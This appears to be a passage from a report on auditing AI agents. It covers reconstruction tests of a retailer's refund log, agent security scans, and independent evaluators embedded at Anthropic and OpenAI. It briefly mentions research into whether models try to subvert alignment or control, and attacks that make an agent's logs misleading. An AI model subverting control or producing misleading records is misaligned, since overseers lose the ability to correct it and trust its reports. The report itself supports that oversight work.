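Nobody seems to have published a full reconstruction test of a commercial agent, so the evidence is indirect. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, classing 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, since an attacker who can make a tool misbehave can also make its log misleading.

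That is plausible, but the scan didn't test any logs. The six projects include a simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning agents, and neither would need an audit trail for refunds. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings on the agent platform OpenClaw, and automated triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design, so the rate may not apply to the six projects. It is still a good reason not to treat 617 as a count of real defects. Nian and colleagues describe the scan as proxy evidence and list predicting auditability from code as an open problem.

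The latest AI Agent Index, for 2025, uses public information to describe 30 prominent commercial agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. Developers shared far more about what their products could do.

A developer may keep good internal records without publishing them, so the figure measures disclosure rather than auditability. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, so some entries may be incomplete. The data is also about a year old, and these products change quickly. Still, it shows that a buyer usually can't judge an agent from public documents and has to ask the developer.

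The AI Agent Index also found that business agents have an autonomy level of 1 or 2 out of 5 during design, and 3 to 5 once deployed. A test during development would therefore miss the conditions that matter most, so the retailer should repeat the test on live cases.

### Who can run the test

The retailer's internal auditors are the obvious people to start with, because they can open every record without transferring it to another company, and a week of their work each quarter is affordable. Since they work for the organisation they are checking, they should report to the board or its audit committee, and the refunds manager should have no say in which cases they pick.

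ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covering areas such as policies, risk assessment and internal audits. A certificate shows that an outside body found a working management system within a stated scope, but it doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a particular refund. A business customer who sees the certificate should ask whether its scope includes the refund agent, and also ask for the results of a reconstruction test.

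Regulators can demand records that a private auditor would have to negotiate for, but they have many companies to supervise and often investigate only after a complaint. A retailer that waits for a regulator to test its log will probably learn about the gaps when it is already facing a complaint.

### Independent evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest AI developers have recently begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Although these evaluators study models and safety practices rather than refund logs, their contracts show which terms matter when an outsider depends on the company it is checking.

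In October 2026, Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

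OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Two of the four have published detailed terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR is free to publish.

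| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for risk assessments | Six weeks on selected alignment evaluations and a handful of models | Six people for four months, on whether models try to subvert alignment or control |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Apollo may explain its limits publicly |
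| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Public reports |

METR's access at Anthropic is clearly broader. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

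OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That conclusion seems right, because an auditor who can speak only to approved staff will find it hard to learn about problems that management doesn't know about or would prefer not to discuss.

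Giving an assessor broad access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them relied on redacted material.

A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter dated 4 December, White (2026) replied for the company that it could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason is serious, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where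 they can't see its evidence.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be a tighter limit, since outsiders have no other way to test those models. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The invented retailer should put a similar term into its contract with an outside auditor, so that readers of the audit report can tell whether the auditor found no problem or was denied access.

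Companies also want time to fix problems before a report appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles OpenAI published in September. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a security hole that attackers could use. The contract should set a maximum, say 30 days, because a company could otherwise delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

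EconoTimes reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest here because it is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, but the point about repeatability is sound. A reconstruction test is easier to repeat than most assessments of a model, because another auditor can reconstruct the same 40 refunds and compare answers.

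### The audit duty in Illinois

All these arrangements are voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the big companies that build the most advanced AI models.

The duty won't apply to most deployers. The invented retailer uses a model that someone else trained, so it isn't a frontier developer, and neither are its payment, translation and log-storage suppliers. Its US model host might be covered, but an audit of how the host manages the risks of its models wouldn't reveal that the retailer's log lacks six approvals.

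Deployers will therefore mostly face a reconstruction test when a customer, insurer or business partner insists on one. The retailer's Indian payment partner, for example, must satisfy its own regulator and could make a yearly test a condition of renewing the contract. The retailer can ask its model host for the same test, though a small customer may get only a completed Auditability Card.
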